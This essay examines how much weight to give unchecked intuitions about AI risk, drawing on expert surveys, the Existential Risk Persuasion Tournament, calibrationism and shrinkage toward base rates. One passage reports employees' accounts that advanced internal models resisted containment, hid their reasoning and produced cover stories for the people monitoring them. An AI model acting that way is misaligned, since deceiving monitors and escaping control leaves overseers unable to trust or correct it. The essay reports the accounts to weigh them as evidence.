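# How much weight to give confident intuitions about AI that cannot be checked

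## Why many confident judgements about AI cannot be checked

People who follow artificial intelligence closely often hold firm views about where it leads. Some expect AI systems to escape human control and kill everyone, while others consider that a fantasy. In most cases nobody has checked the view, or the same person's earlier views of the same kind, against what happened. Psychologists, statisticians and forecasters have developed several methods for handling such convictions, which differ mainly in how much of the original conviction they keep.

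Two public statements from September 2026 show how widely judgements about AI risk vary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to the risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. Fortune (2026) quoted his personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans as "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". On 14 September President Donald Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, an Associated Press story).

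Neither Hubinger nor Trump has a record of past forecasts about whether new technologies end civilisations, though Hubinger knows far more about AI. Hubinger's figure also concerns something that has not happened yet. He rates the risk from current models as low and, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

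Specialists disagree about as widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on this scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks it is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The estimates differ partly because "doom" means extinction to some people and a loss of control over society to others, but that cannot account for a range from nearly zero to nearly one. Some experts' unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the rest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate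 is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

### When a gut feeling deserves trust

An intuition is a judgement that a person reaches without working it out from stated reasons. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) adopts Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. The paper describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they did it, but researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

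Early in his career, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training as a psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt certain that he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt no less certain afterwards.

Validation distinguishes the nurses from the young Kahneman. It means comparing someone's judgements of a given kind with outcomes. An unvalidated intuition is a judgement that a person holds with confidence, has not fully derived from stated reasons, and cannot support with a record of outcomes on questions of that kind. It may well be right, but the holder cannot tell by introspection because, as Kahneman and Klein argue, nothing in the experience distinguishes a correct intuition from a faulty one. Confidence often depends much more on how consistent a person's information is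 than on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can produce a very firm belief. For example, someone may become very confident about AI after hearing ten colleagues repeat the same argument, even though the repetition adds no new argument.

Kahneman had mostly studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. An experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but a trader who senses that a stock will rise does not, because any public information that predicted the rise would already have moved the price. The regularities can be statistical, as in poker, where good judgement improves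 a player's bets but doesn't win every hand. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class as stock picking, because a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

That last step is open to question, because experts would also fail to beat newspaper readers if history had usable regularities but nobody received enough feedback to learn them. Tetlock's result is consistent with both explanations. This matters because, if the regularities exist, careful analysis might find them even though experts have not learned them from experience.

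Some judgements about AI come close to meeting the conditions. An engineer who has launched a hundred training runs has seen recurring cues and learned within days or weeks whether each run's error fell or blew up. When that engineer has a bad feeling about next month's run, colleagues should probably listen, but with some reserve, because the run may be larger than any before it or use a new method. The engineer's experience may then be a poor guide, like that of firefighters who have handled many fires but never one in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding. A forecast of benchmark scores a year ahead meets the conditions less well, because the answer arrives slowly and the models and methods have changed by the time it does.

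People cannot practise judging whether advanced AI will end in an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) and learn from the results, because no one has seen a single case. There may also be no regular patterns to learn. The answer could take decades, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be there to record it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the whole domain as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

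Skill at related tasks may not help much. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are reliable at some parts of their work and not at others, such as auditors who are good with accounts receivable but much less good at spotting signs of fraud. They think this is normal for experts. Hubinger may be an excellent judge of whether an alignment experiment will work, but nobody knows how far that ability extends to predicting whether humanity will survive. LeCun's low estimate has the same problem, so the lack of validation gives no reason to lean towards the reassuring answer.

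### The terms that forecasters use

In an invented example, an AI company announces that it will release a model by the end of June. It has met 8 of the 20 release dates it announced before.

- The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, here 8 out of 20, or 40%.
- The *reference class* is the set of past cases that supplies the base rate, here the company's own 20 announcements. The announcements of all AI companies would form another reasonable class and might give 60%. Choosing between classes takes judgement, and some people deny that advanced AI belongs to any.
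- *Prior odds* express a belief before new evidence arrives. A probability of 40% corresponds to odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3.
- The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the company opens a waiting list in early June, and that it did so before 60% of the dates it met and 20% of the dates it missed. The ratio is 60/20, or 3.
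- *Posterior odds* express the belief after the evidence, and the rule for reaching them is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here that gives 2/3 × 3 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. If the waiting list had appeared equally often before met and missed dates, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would not have changed.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who says 70% on fifty occasions is well calibrated at that level if about 35 of the events occur. The *Brier score* measures overall accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Some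 tournaments use a version that doubles these numbers. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, such as someone who answered two hundred questions about elections, wars and prices over several years and finished with one of the lowest Brier scores.

The same arithmetic shows how hard it is to test Hubinger's forecast. We can treat it as exactly 10% and compare it with a rival view that puts the risk at zero. If humanity is still here in 2036, the 10% forecast scores 0.01 and the rival scores 0. Survival was certain on the rival view and 90% likely on Hubinger's, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, in the rival's favour. An observer who began by giving the two views equal credence would end the decade favouring the rival by only 53% to 47%. If the forecast had been 99% by the same date, survival would count against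 it by a hundred to one. Moderate probabilities of a single event are hard to check, and most of the well-known estimates of AI risk are of that sort.

### How far apart careful forecasters remain

People might disagree less if they took more time over their estimates. The best evidence on this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were specialists in subjects related to existential risk, including around 30 AI experts.

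*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for another round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw other groups' forecasts and discussions and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

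The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, and they also rewarded well-argued written rationales. They could not wait until 2100 to pay prizes, so for the longer questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant also predicted the answers of the other superforecasters and experts and earned more for coming close. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, reported the median answers on AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

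| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these numbers are old as estimates of the risk today. They are more useful as a measure of how much disagreement remains despite effort and incentives.

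Estimates also vary considerably within each group. Among the fifth of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. These results do not establish that the lower figures are more accurate, because the expert subgroup had only five members and reciprocal scoring rewards knowing what other people think. Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat the experts at it only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters, who form a small social circle and have spent a lot of time talking to one another. The short-range results do not settle whom to believe either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run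 accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AI that could fully replace human labour, or transform society as deeply, exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents had given medians of 0.225% and 2% for extinction from AI. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed the technology would exist.

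Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if participants were methodically updating on evidence, but less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when there is less danger of an embarrassing result. They support this explanation by noting that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence fits, but it concerns only one camp, and the sceptics did not move either. Another possibility is that forecasters could not put into words much of what drove their numbers, and so left it out of their written rationales.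 Exchanging arguments would then leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

Whether one believes the specialists or the superforecasters can reverse a practical conclusion. Clancy used XPT forecasts about engineered pathogens to ask whether faster scientific progress is desirable, and calculated that the specialists' answers implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figures, one version of his model implies that science should not be accelerated if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare, whereas with the superforecasters' figures the future would have to be worth enormously more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but these long-run questions have no resolved outcomes that would oblige others to agree with him.

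Hubinger and Trump cannot both be right, so we cannot accept every sincere conviction at face value. But ignoring them all would discard whatever Hubinger has learned from years of work on these systems, along with whatever the sceptics know. We therefore have to decide how much weight, between zero and one, to give an unvalidated intuition, and what should receive the rest.

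## Treating an intuition as evidence of uncertain quality

One way to set that weight is to treat a conviction like a reading from an instrument. An expert's feeling sure that AI will cause a catastrophe is an observation about the expert. An outsider can ask how often such experts feel sure when a claim of this kind is true, and how often they feel sure when it is false. The first frequency divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of the expert's confidence.

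Suppose an observer gives the claim a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, before hearing from the expert. The observer thinks that such experts feel sure 60% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The ratio of these rates is 2, so the odds rise to 2 to 19 and the probability to about 9.5%. If the experts feel sure of half the false claims instead, the ratio is only 1.2 and the probability rises to only about 6%. The experts recognise true claims equally well in both cases, so false alarms account for the whole difference. Someone who feels sure of everything never misses a true claim, but the ratio is then 1 and their confidence provides no evidence.

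Raising the observer's probability from 5% to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 19, so an expert who feels sure of 60% of true claims would have to feel sure of only about 3% of false ones. Nobody can measure these rates for AI catastrophes, so the 60% and the 30% are guesses. The exercise is still useful because anyone who goes from 5% to 50% on one expert's word has in effect assumed a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and should be able to defend it.

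### What agreement among experts adds

If ten experts all feel sure, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and their judgements are independent, the ratios multiply to 1,024 and raise the observer's probability from 5% to 98%. Judgements are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one expert's feeling gives no further clue to another's. Ten people who took the same courses, read the same essays and discuss AI with each other every week do not meet that condition. In the extreme case, their ten feelings provide no more evidence than one, and the combined ratio is still 2.

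Even a slight doubt about independence makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose the observer sees a 1% chance that all ten experts took their view from one source as fallible as a single expert, and otherwise takes them to be independent. The ratio for their unanimous agreement is then about 4, and the 5% becomes about 17%. Ten independent experts would all feel sure of a false claim only about six times in a million, but a shared source would mislead all ten 30% of the time. Even at a 1% chance, a shared source is therefore by far the more likely cause of a unanimous mistake.

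Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This suggests that AI specialists are probably not all repeating one source, but their disagreement also limits how reliable they can be on average. Experts who are unsure also provide evidence. With the figures above, an expert is unsure 40% of the time if the claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 4/7. Hearing from five confident experts and five unsure ones, all independent, would raise an observer's probability from 5% to about 9%, whereas hearing from only the five confident ones would raise it to 63%.

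People who find AI frightening are also more likely to work in AI safety, so most people in the field would feel worried whether or not the danger is real. If 90% of them would feel sure of a catastrophe when one is coming and 85% would when one is not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Selection can work the other way among people who build AI, since those who think it deadly may never join or may resign, as Jacob Coxon did.

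The largest survey of AI researchers avoids some of this problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation offered payment and was kept vague so that people with strong views on AI's future would not dominate the responses. About 15% (2,778 people) replied, and only about a tenth of them had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. The median respondent still gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction, so concern is not confined to people who chose to specialise in it. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. This may be because thinking about the subject gives people reasons to worry or because worried people think about it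 more, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Signs of reliability without a track record

With no record of outcomes, an observer has to look for signs that the expert would have felt differently if the facts had been different. One sign is whether the expert's answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of their questions to random subsets of respondents. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's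 pairs and averaged the curves.

On average, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too, which makes the 69-year gap hard to justify. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may have imagined employers adopting the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. That is plausible, since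 Sarma and colleagues also describe the occupation estimate as requiring economic deployment. The gap therefore combines an effect of wording alone with differences in how people interpreted the question, but it also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

A smaller change of wording also moved the answers. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave a probability for a given year. For machines that can do every task, the point of even odds lay 17 years ahead for those who named years and 34 years ahead for those who gave probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers, before any fitting of curves, and reported these medians:

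| What machines could do better and more cheaply | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

Going from 30% to 2% divides the odds by about 21, whereas the confident expert in the earlier example only doubled them. A forecaster who hears that "AI researchers expect" human-level machines by some date should therefore ask how the survey question was worded before asking how many researchers agreed. Adamczewski found that the task result had received far more publicity than the occupation result. When he combined the two and used medians instead of means, the forecast probability reached 50% in 2073.

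Estimates of extinction risk varied less but were still inconsistent. The median was 5% when respondents were asked whether "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% when they were asked whether human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable. Grace and colleagues describe these answers as mostly consistent, which is fair compared with the dates, but a factor of two is as large as the likelihood ratio in the example. They also mention a much larger discrepancy among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers after seeing examples of the odds of rare events.

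Different people answered the different versions, so these results do not show that any individual contradicted themselves. People can test their own consistency by giving a year one week and a probability the next. Someone whose answers differ widely has good reason to distrust both, but consistent answers are only weak evidence of reliability, because a dogmatic person would also answer consistently.

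It also helps to ask how close the judgement is to questions on which the expert gets feedback, such as whether a training run will fail. But working on AI every day may not make someone good at forecasting even what AI will be able to do. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within about 27 years. Three years later, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. One early result does not discredit a forecast of even odds, but the question was much closer to the respondents' work than whether humanity will survive.

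Agreement among people with different training is stronger evidence than agreement among colleagues, because people with different training are less likely to share a source of error. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a partial example. Its specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100, close to the AI experts' 3%. The two groups had studied different subjects, but both had spent months in the tournament, so their agreement may partly reflect what they read there. Where people trained also affects their answers. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia predicted that machines able to do every task would arrive 11 years earlier than other respondents predicted.

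Finally, an expert may be able to name an observation that would change their conviction. A person who would feel sure whatever happened has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a sincere answer to "what would change your mind?" is some evidence of a higher ratio. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that assumptions behind long timelines would need revision if AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research. People can name such a condition and then ignore it when it is met, so whether they have changed their minds before is better evidence. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. The median answers to the two extinction questions did not change, though the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes in general fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers' views on timing seem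 to respond to new systems much more readily than their views on extinction, perhaps because the new systems carried little information about extinction, or because views on extinction do not depend much on observation.

### When confidence reports something the expert has seen

Some confidence rests on evidence that outsiders lack. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees doubt whether their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The story's more than two dozen sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring it. An employee who is alarmed after reading those test results is relying more on evidence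 than on a hunch.

To weigh testimony of this kind, the observer needs to know whether the models behaved as the sources describe, and how much more probable such behaviour is if developers are going to lose control of AI than if they are not. Suppose those probabilities are 80% and 40%. The ratio is 2, so an observer who began with a 5% probability of losing control and was certain that the behaviour had occurred would arrive at 9.5%. Further witnesses to the same tests can make the observer more certain that it occurred, but they cannot raise the probability above 9.5%. Two dozen sources at two companies have probably seen the same few models, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist.

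The insiders also disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. If they have seen roughly the same tests, much of that disagreement must come from how they interpret the results, and their interpretations are no better validated than anyone else's. Some may know details they cannot share, so a confident insider still deserves more weight than an equally confident outsider. Sacrifices by the companies can help show how serious the private evidence is. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security, and a company is unlikely to accept a delay because of a passing mood.

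### Treating oneself as a thermometer

We treat others as thermometers when we use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. In *On treating oneself and others as thermometers* (2009), the philosopher Roger White asks whether we should treat our own beliefs the same way. If Yann LeCun treated his own beliefs this way too, he could not reasonably trust his conviction over Roman Yampolskiy's without some prior reason to think that he himself was more likely to be right. The same would hold for Yampolskiy. White suggests on probabilistic grounds that this predicament may be less bad than it looks.

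Calibrationism is a stricter position. It holds that a person's credence, or degree of belief, should equal their expected reliability. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, explains it with a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns that the altitude may be impairing the pilot's reasoning, and that pilots in this position get such calculations right only half the time. Many people think the pilot's confidence should fall to 50%. If ground control had said 60%, a calibrationist would recommend 60%.

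The pilot must estimate this reliability without relying on the calculation in question. Otherwise the pilot could reply, "There is enough fuel, and I concluded that there is, so this must be one of the times when I am right." People reason similarly when they cite their early recognition that AI is dangerous as proof of their good judgement about whether it is. The method suits one conviction at a time, because estimating the reliability of one judgement means trusting others for the moment.

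Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects that calibrationism rests on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when interpreting a test for it. For example, if 50 of 1,000 claims are true, and a person judges 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones correctly, they will accept 30 true claims and 380 false ones. Their judgements are right 60% of the time, but only about 7% of the claims they accept (30 of 410) are true. A calibrationist who used the overall figure would be 60% confident in an accepted claim.

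With a prior probability *p* and a reliability *r* that is the same for true and false claims, the correct credence after judging a claim true is

*p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*))

This equals *r* when *p* is 50%, so calibrationism gives the right answer for a pilot who had no idea about the fuel before calculating. It equals *p* when *r* is 50%, and *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* concludes that learning an instrument does no better than chance should return us to whatever we believed before the reading. Someone who thought AI catastrophe was 5% likely, became convinced of it, and then decided that the conviction was worth no more than a coin toss should go back to 5%. Settling on 50% out of modesty would raise their estimate as much as evidence with a ratio of 19.

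A calibrationist could answer Isaacs by defining reliability as the share of accepted claims that are true, which already includes the base rate. In the example that share is 7%, and the two approaches agree. But then the calibrationist needs a prior like anyone else, and a person's reliability no longer depends on the person alone. Schoenfield has a separate objection. If credence should match expected reliability whatever the evidence supports, then in a wide range of cases a person who has badly misread the evidence counts as rational merely for being as confident as their expected reliability warrants. Tying credence to what the evidence supports would avoid this, but people with impaired reasoning are in a poor position to know what it supports.

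*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* also identifies a limit to the thermometer comparison. Before take-off, the pilot would say that a given set of gauge readings makes it likely or unlikely that there is enough fuel, regardless of anyone's oxygen supply. A perfect reasoner with the readings would learn nothing more about the fuel from the pilot's opinion. An expert's intuition is useful to people who lack the expert's evidence or cannot work out what it implies, and less useful the more of this they can work out themselves.

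The most common practical mistake is to count the same reasons twice. Suppose an observer who puts the probability that AI will escape control at 5% reads an argument for that claim, gives it a likelihood ratio of 2, and moves to 9.5%. The observer then learns that an expert feels sure, and doubles the odds again to reach about 17%. If the expert feels sure only because of that argument, the observer should have stayed at 9.5%. The ratio for the expert's confidence should be how often experts who know the argument feel sure when the claim is true, divided by how often they feel sure when it is false. It exceeds 1 only if the expert has something to add, such as unpublished results or more skill at finding flaws in the argument.

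This mistake is harder to avoid with one's own convictions. To use a feeling about AI as evidence, a person needs a starting probability that the feeling has not already influenced. Someone who has worried about AI for ten years may not remember having one, and will have to find it elsewhere.

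## Moving an intuition part of the way toward a base rate

Past cases can supply the missing starting point. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) sets out a procedure for combining them with an expert's intuition. It begins with a mistake that experts tend to make. Suppose an editor reads the manuscript of a novel and feels that only one recent book in twenty was more impressive. If asked to predict its sales, the editor will probably name a figure that only one book in twenty exceeds. The prediction is then as extreme as the impression, although the editor would admit that sales are hard to predict. If impressions had no relation to sales, the best forecast for every manuscript would be the average. Kahneman and Tversky's earlier experiments, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found this habit in both sophisticated and naive subjects.

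The correction has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, here books of the same type.
2. Find out how outcomes in that class vary. The average book sells 4,000 copies.
3. Write down the intuitive estimate. The editor says 12,000.
4. Estimate the correlation between such estimates and outcomes, where 0 means that the estimates are useless and 1 that they are perfect. An editor without records can ask how often they would correctly say which of two manuscripts will sell more. If the answer is a proportion *p*, then 2*p* − 1 roughly approximates the correlation. This editor says 80%, which gives 0.6.
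5. Move that fraction of the way from the average to the intuitive estimate. Here that gives 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

The editor may object that the figure of 12,000 already allowed for uncertainty. To check, the editor can compare the share of manuscripts that made a stronger impression than this one with the share of books that sold more than 12,000 copies. If both are about 5%, the editor matched the prediction to the impression, and the correction applies. If 15% of books sold more than 12,000, the editor had already moved toward the average, and the full correction would move the prediction too far.

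Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated the procedure. The fourth step is probably the weakest, because people remember their successes and overestimate in hindsight how predictable events were.

### Where the weight comes from

Suppose that true values in the reference class vary around an average *m* with variance *T*. A reading *x* is the true value plus an error, which averages zero, has variance *S* and is unrelated to the true value. The readings then have variance *T* + *S*. The slope of the line that best predicts true values from readings is their covariance divided by the variance of the readings. The covariance is just *T*, because the error is unrelated to the true value, so the best estimate is

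estimate = *m* + *w* × (*x* − *m*), where *w* = *T*/(*T* + *S*)

This is the standard formula for shrinkage, which means moving an unreliable estimate part of the way toward an average. The weight *w* is 1 when there is no error and falls toward 0 as the error grows.

The correlation between readings and true values is the square root of *T*/(*T* + *S*), so the formula's weight is the correlation squared. Kahneman's rule uses the correlation itself but gives the same answer, because it starts from a prediction matched to the impression, and matching has already multiplied the distance from average by the correlation once. Suppose that sales have a standard deviation of 3,000 copies and the editor's errors have one of 4,000. The readings then have a standard deviation of 5,000, the correlation is 0.6 and *w* is 0.36. A reading 10,000 above average is two standard deviations above the average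 reading. An editor who matches prediction to impression therefore predicts sales two standard deviations above average sales, or 6,000 copies above. Kahneman's rule takes 0.6 of the 6,000 and the formula takes 0.36 of the 10,000, and both give 3,600.

When someone gives a number based on an intuition about AI, it is often unclear whether it is a matched estimate or a raw reading. If the correlation is 0.3, a matched estimate should get a weight of 0.3, and a raw reading only 0.09.

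### A date and a probability

Suppose the baseline for the arrival of human-level AI is 2060 and someone's gut estimate is 2030. The person thinks they could correctly predict which of two AI milestones will come first 65% of the time, which gives a weight of 0.3. The corrected date is 2060 − 0.3 × 30, or 2051. If the gut estimate is a raw reading, the weight is 0.09 and the corrected date is 2057.

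The corrected date is still very uncertain. Kahneman and Tversky note that, under standard assumptions, the range of likely outcomes for a single case is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, where *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, the range is still about 95% as wide.

The answer also depends on whether we compare times by their difference or by their ratio. Counted from 2026, the baseline is 34 years away and the gut estimate is 4. Someone who compares ratios treats going from 4 years to 8 as being as big a change as going from 17 to 34. They would move 0.3 of the way from the baseline to the gut estimate on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 18 years, or 2044.

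For probabilities the scale can matter even more. With a baseline of 1% for an AI catastrophe, a gut estimate of 50% and the same weight of 0.3, averaging the probabilities gives 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 16%. Averaging the log odds (the natural logarithms of the odds) instead gives about 4%. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, or log odds of about −4.6, and 50% is even odds, or log odds of 0. Their weighted average is about −3.2, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 25. Someone averaging log odds would need a weight of about 0.63 to reach 16%.

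Averaging probabilities makes sense if there is a 30% chance that the intuition is the right guide and a 70% chance that the base rate is. Averaging log odds treats the intuition as evidence. Moving from a base rate of 1% to an intuition of 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 99, and giving the intuition a weight of 0.3 reduces that ratio to about 4.

Each method has a weakness. If we average probabilities, a gut estimate of 50% with a weight of 0.3 makes the answer at least 15%, however rare the event. With a baseline of one in ten thousand, the answer is still about 15%, whereas averaging log odds gives about 0.16%. But averaging log odds gives great influence to people who are nearly certain. At the same weight, a gut estimate of 99.99%, the figure Roman Yampolskiy has given, raises the 1% baseline to 31% if we average probabilities and 39% if we average log odds. If we average log odds with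 a gut estimate of exactly 0% or 100%, the answer equals that estimate at any weight above zero. Log odds therefore seem better for rare events, as long as nobody claims certainty.

### When nobody knows the correlation

Analysts can estimate the weight from data when there are many comparable cases. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a shrinkage method on experiments at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did. For AI catastrophe, there are no outcomes to compare with anyone's intuitions, so any single weight is a guess. It is more honest to calculate the answer for a range of weights and see whether the decision changes.

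| Weight on the intuition | Date | Probability, averaging probabilities | Probability, averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2057 | 6% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 2051 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2045 | 26% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 2039 | 35% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 2033 | 45% | 39% |

Suppose a precaution is justified if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. Any weight on the intuition above about 0.15 then justifies it on either scale, so people who disagree about whether the weight should be 0.3 or 0.7 don't need to settle that disagreement. If a more expensive precaution requires a probability above 10%, a weight of 0.18 is enough when we average probabilities, but we need 0.52 when we average log odds. For weights between those two, the precaution is justified only if we average probabilities. A measure that makes sense only if catastrophe is more likely than not isn't justified at any weight, because neither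 the baseline nor the intuition is above 50%.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Shrinkage matters more when people pick out a claim because it looks impressive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision-maker who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, and all of that is error. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

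Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper put the average disappointment in that case at 0.22, but their 2007 correction raised it to 0.54.

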